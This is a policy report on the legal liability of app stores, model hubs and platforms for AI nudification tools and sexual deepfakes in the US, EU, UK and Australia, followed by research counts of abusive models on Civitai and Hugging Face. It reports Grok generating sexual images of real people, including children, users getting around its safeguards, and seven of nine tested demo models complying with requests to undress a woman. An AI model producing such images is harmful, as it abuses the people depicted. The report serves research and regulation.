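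The person in the image, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state in good faith that she did not consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act gives platforms some reason to remove doubtful images, because they may be liable for leaving up an unlawful image but not for removing a lawful one in good faith.

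The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties of just over $53,000 per violation. Victims cannot sue a platform for breaching the duty.

The duty covers published images, not the tools that made them. If an uploader illustrates an adapter's page with a fake nude of an actress, she can have the picture removed from the hub, but the Act gives her no right to have the adapter removed. The Act also does not help a woman whose colleague makes a picture with an app and keeps it on his phone. It does not cover voice clones, because they are not visual depictions. Each removal is a small burden on the platform, but policing the tools it hosts would not reduce the number of requests much, because most of the images probably come from tools on other sites.

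### California's AB 621

California has gone further towards regulating the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), or AB 621, lets people depicted in digitally made sexual images sue anyone who creates and discloses them without consent, and anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct. It treats whoever operates a "deepfake pornography service" as creating and disclosing the images. The term covers any website, app or similar service whose "primary purpose" is to make such images.

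A company that provides services to one of these businesses can become liable after a public prosecutor or a person shown in an image sends it evidence that it is enabling the deepfake service to operate. The evidence must name the service, describe the company's help and include the sender's contact details. If the company prominently displays a reporting address, the sender must use it. The company then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop helping, unless a court allows more time for a police investigation. If it misses the deadline, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse.

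The presumption spares the victim from proving what somebody at Apple or Google knew, but only the victim or a prosecutor can trigger it. Researchers and journalists find many of these apps, and their reports do not start the 30 days, although a plaintiff could still use them to prove actual knowledge. A host can avoid the presumption by waiting for a notice from a victim or prosecutor and acting within 30 days. As in the theory of notice and takedown, hosts therefore have a good reason to respond to notices but very little reason to look for these apps before receiving one.

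A person in an image who wins her case can recover the defendant's gains from the images, punitive damages, legal fees, and either her actual losses or statutory damages. Statutory damages run from $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can also sue, without proving actual harm, and obtain $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if there was malice.

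Two parts of the text limit these powers. The "primary purpose" test covers an app that its maker sells for undressing people, but probably not a general image editor that can also undress them. A face-swapping app that accepts nude pictures falls in between. Under the law, a disclaimer against non-consensual use is not a defence, so makers cannot rely on their terms of service, but a prosecutor still has to show what the app is mainly for. AB 621 also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects. If the Ninth Circuit decides that processing payments is publishing, much of the case against app stores under AB 621 will fail.

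### San Francisco's letters

David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, has made the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to hosts. On 16 July 2026, he sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple about eight apps and to Google about five. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026) reports that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography, because they hosted the apps, handled the payments and kept a share of the money.

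Chiu gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Both the accusation and the figure match AB 621. A city attorney counts as a public prosecutor under that law, so letters like these could also start its 30-day period. Chiu also asked the companies to end their payment arrangements with the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps. The payment demand follows the distinction Judge Davila drew in the casino cases. The request for regular checks is legally weaker, because AB 621 requires a company to stop serving a named business but not to look for others.

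The apps mostly presented themselves as face-swapping tools, so Apple or Google could have disputed the apps' primary purpose. Both companies instead removed some or all of the apps Chiu had named, so no court has decided the question. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (3 December 2026), Jenna Sherman of the advocacy group UltraViolet Action was still urging state attorneys general to hold app stores accountable.

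Chiu used different laws against Meta. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a letter of 9 September, he wrote that Meta had approved and distributed paid advertisements containing apparent CSAM, many of them for image-generating apps. He asked whether Meta had met its federal duty to report the material, and noted that failing to do so might also breach California's unfair competition law. This approach largely avoids Section 230 because the duty to report belongs to Meta itself, whoever made the advertisement. But it works only for CSAM, since federal law contains no similar duty to report a nudify app that targets adults.

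### The suits over Grok

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok. They are suing SpaceX, which bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February. The states say that Grok produced sexual images of real people, including children, and that the company misled the public about its safety and profited from the feature. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that both states are suing under consumer protection law and seeking damages, penalties and court orders. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering a suit, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

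The states sued SpaceX under consumer protection law, which treats X's users as the injured party, even though a woman in one of the pictures may never have had an account. In the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Attorney General Jay Jones says the suit seeks justice for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" whom the company misled. The states probably chose this law because it lets them sue over the company's own statements as well as the images. Google's victory in the scam-app case shows that this approach does not always work, but Google's Play Store only listed the scam apps, whereas SpaceX's own model made the pictures.

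More than a dozen suits by individuals are also pending. Women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations brought a proposed class action, and in September a federal judge in California refused to pause it or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the company is liable. SpaceX blames the users, saying they broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and it has sued at least two of them.

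Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools themselves. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. The law defines this as altering or generating an image to show an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it was that person's, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Unlike AB 621, the ban does not depend on an app's primary purpose, so it could cover a general image editor. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*.

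xAI sued to block the law as a restriction on free speech. District Judge Donovan Frank twice refused, finding that the company had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit disagreed on 2 October and put the law on hold while the case continues, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. For now, the American law with the largest penalty for providing these tools has no effect.

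### How large the expected penalty is

Courts have imposed few penalties that can serve as a guide. In June 2025, Briver LLC, which San Francisco had accused of operating two nudify websites, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025) calls this the city's first judgment of its kind. By February 2026, the city attorney had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Briver was a maker, not a host, but for most kinds of host, an estimate of the financial risk still has to combine the Briver figure with the amounts in the statutes.

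The chances in the table are guesses, based on how strong each host's protection under Section 230 appears to be. The app store row uses $25,000 for each of Apple's eight apps. The advertisement row uses $2,500, the maximum under California's unfair competition law, for each of the 332 advertisements in Chiu's letter to Meta.

| Host | Penalty if a case succeeds | Assumed chance in a year | Expected penalty |
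|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that stores adapters | $100,000 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Hub that runs demos | $100,000 | 5% | $5,000 |
| App store | $200,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| Social platform that sells advertisements | $830,000 | 10% | $83,000 |
| Platform that runs its own model | Over $500 million | Already reflected in the figure | Up to about $500 million |

The last row comes from SpaceX's accounts. The company has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Grok's share must be smaller than the total, but companies normally set money aside only for losses they consider probable, so SpaceX seems to expect to pay a substantial amount.

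For the other hosts, the guesses about probability hardly matter, because even at 100% each would owe less than $1 million. That is too little to change the behaviour of Apple or Meta, and the penalties may also be less than a store earns from the apps. TechSpot cites an estimate that about 100 nudify-capable apps had brought in $120 million. At a 30% commission, the stores would have received $36 million, or about $360,000 per app. A $25,000 penalty would equal about 7% of that per-app amount.

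How much a store risks depends on whether a court counts each app or each picture as a violation. If it counted each picture, 15 would be enough to cost a store more than its average commission, and a thousand would cost $25 million. Many victims suing separately could have a similar effect. States have also obtained far larger sums from hosts on other grounds. Sherman cites Meta's $17 billion settlement with a group of states in August 2026 over social media addiction.

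Under the Take It Down Act, the FTC can seek about $53,000 from a platform that fails to remove one picture after a valid request. A store that ignores a prosecutor's notice about the app that made the picture may owe less than half that amount under AB 621.

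## Law in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

A host in the European Union, unlike one in the United States, can lose its legal protection if it learns about an abusive tool and leaves it up, and the largest fines are a percentage of worldwide turnover. Hosts also face large penalties in the United Kingdom and Australia. All three jurisdictions have begun to regulate nudification tools as well as the images they produce, but the rules fit app makers better than model hubs.

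### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives hosts a conditional safe harbour. A company that stores information for its users is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal, or if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it after finding out. In a claim for damages, a host also loses protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Whether a host that loses the safe harbour is liable depends on national law about helping someone else break the law.

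Under the DSA, EU governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, and a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it searched for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. This only partly removes the incentive not to look, because a host still has to act on what it finds.

Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A host counts as knowing about the content if the report is precise enough for a diligent host to see that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A report about an app that its maker sells for creating nude images of classmates would probably meet that standard, while a report about an adapter that reproduces an actress's face might not. Anyone can send a report, including researchers and journalists, whose findings do not start the 30-day period under California's AB 621.

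Illegal content under the DSA includes information about illegal products and services. If another law forbids an app, the app's listing can therefore be illegal content even when the listing shows nothing sexual.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services spread illegal content or contribute to gender-based violence, reduce those risks, pay for outside audits and keep a public archive of advertisements. The risk assessment comes close to a duty to look for misuse, since an app store can hardly assess the risk from nudify apps without finding out how many it lists. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

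The Commission designated Apple's App Store, Google Play, Facebook, Instagram and X (then Twitter) as very large platforms in April 2023. It does not appear to have designated any model hub. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale, and Hugging Face published no comparable figure. With about 18 million users worldwide, Hugging Face is probably still below the threshold, although the DSA also counts visitors who never open an account.

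### The gap between the DSA and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act resembles product safety law. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system for something other than a purely personal activity. The Act also covers providers outside the EU, such as American app makers.

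Gorwa and Veale argue that neither the DSA nor the AI Act fully covers model hubs. The DSA's strictest duties depend on how many people use a site, but a model affects most people indirectly, through the much smaller number of developers who download it. An app built on a hosted model could have a million customers who never visit the hub. The AI Act treats a hub as neither the developer nor the user of the models it stores. Regulators could try to classify a hub as a distributor, but this would make it responsible for its users' uploads roughly as a shop is for its stock, which would conflict with the DSA's safe harbour.

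The argument is right about who has to look for abusive models, but a hub still has legal duties. The requirement to have a reporting system and the conditional safe harbour apply to hosts of any size. Gorwa and Veale themselves note that smaller platforms must enforce their terms proportionately, and that market surveillance law lets AI regulators order takedowns. National regulators can also fine a smaller host up to 6% of its turnover, which would be about $9 million for Hugging Face, far more than the $100,000 assumed earlier for a hub in the United States. But a hub doesn't have to do the annual risk assessment, so it has good reason to answer reports and little reason to search for abusive models before reports arrive.

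### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added nudification to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers CSAM.

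A provider can breach the ban by supplying a system intended for this purpose. It can also breach it by supplying a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can produce the material without significant technical modification. The ban can therefore cover a general image editor that undresses people on request, however its maker describes it, whereas AB 621 probably cannot.

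The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard works much like a negligence rule. A provider with good filters does not break the law just because one user gets past them, but it must correct misuse that it observes or others report.

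The ban does not cover cartoons, or edits to an existing nude picture that do not increase what it exposes. Unlike a provider, a deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act does not count people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so a man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph for his own use is left to criminal law.

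AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had asked lawmakers to limit the ban to systems without adequate safeguards, and warned that it could go too far with open-source AI. The final text limits the ban in this way for systems that have other purposes. On open-source AI, it makes the standard for a reasonable correction depend on how the provider released the system. This is sensible, since a developer cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers, but the law therefore requires less once the model's files have been released.

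### Whether a host can breach the ban

A host can breach the AI Act's ban if it is also the provider. SpaceX is the provider of Grok, and Civitai is probably the provider of the image generator on its own site. An app store is normally not the provider of the apps it carries. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and the app's maker does the first two. Apple could probably leave a banned app in its store without breaching the Act itself.

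It is less clear who counts as the provider of a hosted demo. The user who built the demo appears to be the provider, but Hugging Face supplies the web page and the computing power.

The ban may not cover downloads at all. It applies to AI *systems*, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. On that reading, an adapter on a download page is not a system, although anyone who builds an app around it is responsible for the app. It is also unclear whether adding an adapter to a base model is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the base model's developer does not have to prevent what the two can do together.

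New guidelines may settle some of this. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the ban. The Commission is consulting on a new draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban may affect app stores more through the DSA than through the AI Act. A banned app is an illegal product, so its listing is probably illegal content. A report from anyone can then give the store the knowledge that ends its safe harbour. Before 2 December, the person reporting the app would have had to identify another law it broke.

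The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But for small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure. If a regulator could find an app maker with a turnover of €1 million, the fine would be at most €70,000.

Some countries are not yet ready to impose these fines. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework. Belgium still has to pass a law appointing its authorities and has no date for the vote. This matters less for Grok because the regulation lets the Commission supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms.

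### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services with sufficient links to the UK where people can encounter what other users upload. This covers social platforms and, very likely, model hubs, because the Act counts "data of any description" as content. App stores mostly fall outside it, though ministers can add duties for them.

Services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk and swiftly remove any illegal content they know about. For offences on a priority list, including sharing NCII, they must also try to prevent users from encountering the material. These duties apply even without a complaint and to services with fewer than 45 million users, so a hub must do some of the checking that the DSA leaves to its discretion. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever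 is greater.

In January 2026, the UK government announced that it would also designate creating NCII and requesting its creation as priority offences (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, added a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images, with personal criminal liability for some failures (Osborne Clarke, *Online Safety*). The amendment to the bill requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take down reported images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). One late removal might therefore not breach the duty, whereas under the American Take It Down Act it could cost a platform about $53,000. The UK duty may not be in force yet, since only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

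The ban on nudification tools did start that day. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating fake intimate images of a person. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which avoids the EU's difficulty over whether a file is a system. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for that use. The accused has a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A company's directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence.

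Hosts are exempt for storing a user's file if they did not know, when the user supplied it, that it was or contained a nudification tool, and they removed it promptly after finding out. This suits a hub that stores adapters without checking them. Apple is in a weaker position because it reviews every app before listing it, so a prosecutor could argue that it knew from the start. The exemption covers only storage, so Hugging Face could not safely rely on it when running demos, nor could Civitai when generating pictures with the models it stores.

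If uploading a nudification model is now a crime, the file itself may be illegal content under the Online Safety Act, in which case a hub that knows about it would have to remove it. This reading could be challenged because offences outside the Act's priority list count only if the victim is an individual, and it is not clear who the victim is when nobody has used the model yet.

The law's reach abroad is also limited. It expressly covers overseas acts by companies formed in the UK, but the large hosts are American, so a prosecutor would have to show that a host based in California supplied the tool in England or Wales.

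A separate offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools made or adapted for creating CSAM. It also bans possessing them, carries up to five years in prison and has a similar exemption for hosts. It had not come into force by July 2026. In May 2026, the UK government stated in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material that such models were "not currently illegal in the UK". Gorwa and Veale had argued that an older law might already cover some of these models, because it bans data that a person can convert into an indecent image of a child. The government's statement gives hosts less reason to worry about that argument until the new offence takes effect.

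### Australia

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has dealt with nudify services and a model hub. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the Commissioner enforces industry codes and standards, and can also order a service to remove an intimate image within 24 hours. The standards include a category for platforms that distribute AI models, so Australia does not have to regulate model hubs under a law written with social media in mind.

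The first case began on 8 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology company*. In a formal warning to the company behind several nudify services, eSafety said the services did little to prevent the creation of CSAM and even marketed a "schoolgirl" option. Education Today's *'Nudifying' Australian School Children Prevented* reports that the company blocked Australian users that November.

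The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, also said that Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make sexual material depicting real children. After her office raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms. According to Medianet (2025), its account holders must now take steps to minimise the risks of the models they upload, specifically to stop people using them to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face has to enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own safety work. If it does not, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

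Australia can penalise a host for failing to enforce its own written rules, which is an improvement. But Hugging Face's duty still begins only when it learns of a breach, and the change does not cover sexual images of adults. AI Forensics tested hosted demos in July 2026, eight months after the change, and still found hardly any moderation.

In 2026, the Commissioner turned to codes that protect children from pornography and other age-restricted material. The Commissioner formally directed one nudify service with 50,000 Australian visits a month to introduce age checks within 14 days, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. That service and two associated ones then restricted access for Australians. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reports that seven of the country's most-used nudify services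 were offline or complying by 26 June.

These are among the clearest results any regulator has obtained against nudify services, but the legal demand was fairly modest. A service could comply with the direction by checking its customers' ages and continue to make fake nude images of women. The services that left chose to give up their Australian customers instead, which does not protect people in other countries. The Commissioner said in November 2025 that she was working with the government on further restrictions.

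### What each law could cost a host

| Law | What triggers the duty | Are tools covered? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Knowledge, or 45 million users for the risk duties | If another law makes the tool illegal | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU nudification ban | Supplying a system, or using one to make banned material | Systems yes, downloadable files uncertain | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
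| UK Online Safety Act | Carrying users' content with a link to the UK | Possibly, where supplying the tool is a crime | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| UK nudification offence | Making or supplying a tool, or knowingly storing one | Yes | Three years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Australian codes and standards | Offering a covered service, or learning of a breach of terms | Yes, mainly to protect children | A$49.5 million |

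The fixed maximum fines matter most to hubs. Ten per cent of Hugging Face's revenue would be about $15 million, which is less than the UK's fixed maximum of £18 million, and the Australian maximum does not depend on revenue. The percentages matter far more for Apple, Google and Meta. Each has a turnover above $100 billion, so a 6% fine would exceed $6 billion.

A 0.6% chance of such a fine would offset the roughly $36 million in commission estimated earlier for nudify-capable apps, before counting the cost of review. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If a store expected a fine the size of X's, the chance would have to be about 25%.

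## Model hubs: counts of models and tests of safeguards

American law gives model hubs little reason to look for abusive models, and European law mostly requires them to respond to reports. Several groups of researchers have counted the models on these hubs, chiefly on Civitai and Hugging Face. One group has also tested how demos hosted on Hugging Face respond to requests for nude pictures.

### Early moderation at three hubs

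Hugging Face at first had no content policy for models. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale describe how the company improvised a response in public. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely.

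In its August 2022 policy, Hugging Face set rules for comments and discussions but only asked for feedback on how to treat models. In June 2023, it extended its rules to models and said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Enforcement could be strict when somebody complained. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping appear to sing. It cited a clause prohibiting political uses in the licence of an underlying project, and later said that the rights holder had requested the removal. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the files worldwide. Many people would call a singing Xi legitimate satire, but Hugging Face was willing to remove the model when it had a written rule and a complainant.

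GitHub has the longest record of judging software with both good and bad uses. In 2018, it limited the face-swapping project to logged-in users, and it seems to have lifted that restriction the next year. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies of the undressing program on the site in autumn 2023, four years after GitHub removed the earlier ones.

Mistaken removals can also be expensive. In 2020, GitHub took down a program for downloading YouTube videos after the record industry complained, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. A small hub could not easily afford that much legal work.

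Civitai opened in late 2022 with virtually no moderation and, as far as Gorwa and Veale could tell, little or no advice on policy. By 2023, it had grown to an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month and had raised $5 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Users liked it because each model's page displayed large sample pictures, which most Hugging Face pages lacked.

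### Counts of models

The first large count, *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), covers roughly Civitai's first year. Wei and colleagues collected the public records of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images posted up to 15 December 2023. About 84% of the models were LoRAs or a close variant. Going by the tags on each item, 17% of models and 72% of images were adult, and 24% of models and 33% of images depicted real people.

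Civitai's own labels gave lower figures for models, with 9% labeled as adult and 16% as depicting real people. Estimates of the problem's size therefore depend a good deal on whose labels a researcher uses. But that 16% still amounts to 13,516 models that Civitai's own system had already marked as depicting real people.

Adult models received 3.3 times as many downloads as other models and almost twice as much in tips. Users posted an average of 11 images made with each model of a real person, compared with 28 for other models. Users may have been less interested in these models, or those who make pictures of real women may tend not to post them. The records contain only what users chose to share, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

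*Deepfakes on Demand* looked more closely at models of real people. It counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five were LoRAs. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. The "Celebrity" tag was applied loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had tags connecting their subject with Instagram, and one of these subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

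These 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and half of the accounts had uploaded only one each.

The tags are weaker evidence of how people used the models. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to omit the "nude" tag. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and their evidence of sexual intent comes from names, tags and descriptions.

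They then compared the two hubs by reading the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular image-model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, which was released in August 2024.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, models of real people | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux models examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, models of real people | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

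Across both families, models of real people made up about 4% of the sample on Hugging Face and 18% on Civitai, and 96% of them depicted women. The comparison is a little unfair to Civitai, because the researchers examined only LoRAs there, the usual format for copying a face. They also left out rarely used models on both sites. Still, the gap is too wide for these sampling choices to explain all of it.

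Hugging Face's lower share may be due more to its audience of researchers and companies than to its policing. Its consent rule applied to the models themselves, while Civitai's covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not the model. But Hugging Face seems to have enforced its rule mainly after complaints, and nearly 200 models that probably broke it were still available.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, report a much larger number. For a later version of the paper, they searched the two hubs in May 2026 for terms often used as code for NCII and CSAM, and the search returned over 29,000 models, particularly on Civitai. They warn that a matching name does not show what a model is for, and some of the terms are everyday words that could appear in the name of an ordinary portrait model. On Civitai they counted only adult models, which removes some innocent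 matches, but an adult model need not depict anyone real. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of abusive models. It mainly indicates how many listings a moderator starting from those terms would have to check.

The most recent count covers eight hubs. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, took 99 search terms from the hubs' policies, ran them through each site's search engine, and had an AI model sort the results by what their descriptions advertised. They found 23,947 models offering something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Of these, 10,678 were on Civitai, 621 were on Hugging Face, and 8,318 were on an archive that lists copies of models from other sites. Two human experts checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the AI model's sorting 90% of the time.

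This total includes many models unrelated to NCII. About 76% of the models offered sexual content, much of it legal and not depicting any particular person, and 38% copied characters or other protected works (a model could fall into several categories). Only 935, or 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person. Wang and colleagues also counted versions and copies of the same model separately, and 41% of the total were copies that one hub had taken from another.

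The count of models of real people fell from 34,439 to 935. Civitai banned such models in May 2025, between the two counts, which must explain part of the fall, but the methods also differed. *Deepfakes on Demand* collected everything with one tag, while Wang and colleagues could find only models that matched their search terms and openly advertised a prohibited use. The fall therefore does not mean that almost all models of real people had disappeared.

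The count for Hugging Face is almost certainly too low for the same reason. Wang and colleagues traced some of the archive's listings to 3,820 files stored on Hugging Face, in 942 collections belonging to 424 accounts. Four-fifths of those collections had no description or an empty one, so a search of descriptions will miss them. Hugging Face would not need to rely on descriptions, because it can see who uploads thousands of files.

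### What Civitai's own market rewarded

Civitai's bounties are more direct evidence of demand, because users had to offer money for what they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Buyers usually attached example pictures and paid in Buzz, the site's currency, which cost $1 per 1,000. By the time of collection, 84% had paid out.

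Most bounties (62%) asked for a LoRA, which the buyer could reuse, rather than a finished picture. Adult requests made up 48% of the total, and more than half of each week's requests from about September 2024. The adult category also covers graphic violence, which Civitai rates in the same band as partial nudity.

Adult bounties paid an average of $6.00, compared with $5.30 for others. The market was tiny, with about $27,000 in recorded rewards over 15 months, though some buyers seem to have paid extra contributors privately.

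Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 requests for images or models of real people, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly adult, but that count probably understates the demand for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), for two reasons. The AI model that helped sort the requests would not process explicit images, so it had only the titles and descriptions of adult requests. More importantly, a buyer who attaches innocent examples and asks for a LoRA of an actress receives a file that can also help make sexual pictures of her.

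Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages saying that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed and that the person could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-adult requests but only 58% of the adult ones, where it mattered most. There were only 24 adult requests, ten of which lacked the notice. The gap could be due to chance or to how Civitai identified these pages.

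The persistence of these bounties is harder to excuse. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. One employee could read all 323 short pages in a day or two. The money at stake was also negligible, since Civitai would have earned only about $1,700 from all 323 at the average price of a non-adult bounty, even if it had kept the whole amount.

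The 34,439 celebrity models in *Deepfakes on Demand* had also received only about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. If Civitai tolerated models of real people for commercial reasons, it must have been because they attracted visitors who might then pay for other things. The models were downloaded fifteen million times, and that traffic could well be valuable to a site that sells image generation.

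Sellers can also make money outside the hub. Wang and colleagues describe one campaign of 668 models across three sites that advertised a custom model-making service with 914 completed orders. In such cases the hub provides free advertising and has no share of the sale to lose.

### Tests of hosted demos

The number of models on a hub is a poor guide to how easily someone with no technical skill can use one. AI Forensics tested this on Hugging Face's hosted demos. On 25 June 2026, it identified the nine leading models behind the demos that Hugging Face ranked highest by default in its image-editing category. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, so that no real person was involved, and asked it to undress her. They did not disguise the request or try to get around a filter. Seven of the nine models complied.

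To learn what visitors ask for, researchers published an image-editing demo that recorded requests without producing any pictures. The demo had no tag suggesting adult use and received 1,081 requests within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That is around 650 requests, or three in five of the total. Women were the targets in 95% of cases.

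Engadget reports that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which would be about 50 in a week. Any demo that fulfilled such a request would have produced child sexual abuse material.

These figures count submissions, and a visitor who received no picture may have tried several times. People who wanted to undress a classmate were perhaps more persistent than people with innocent edits to make. Innocent edits can also be made in any mainstream photo program, while people whose requests those programs refuse have to look elsewhere. The 73% is therefore not a good estimate of what people in general want from image editors. This should not reassure Hugging Face, however, because it suggests that unfiltered demos attract the users whom other companies turn away.

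Only 3% of the Hugging Face demos that AI Forensics audited showed signs of checking generated images before displaying them. The group argues that Hugging Face does more than store these tools, because it helps users compare and improve them.

A determined person could get around better safeguards on demos by downloading a model and running it at home. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the safeguards would still help, because many offenders are teenagers with few technical skills. They cite research on piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can pay to watch it, while there is no lawful substitute for a nude picture of a classmate. But the research does show that a small inconvenience can change what casual users do.

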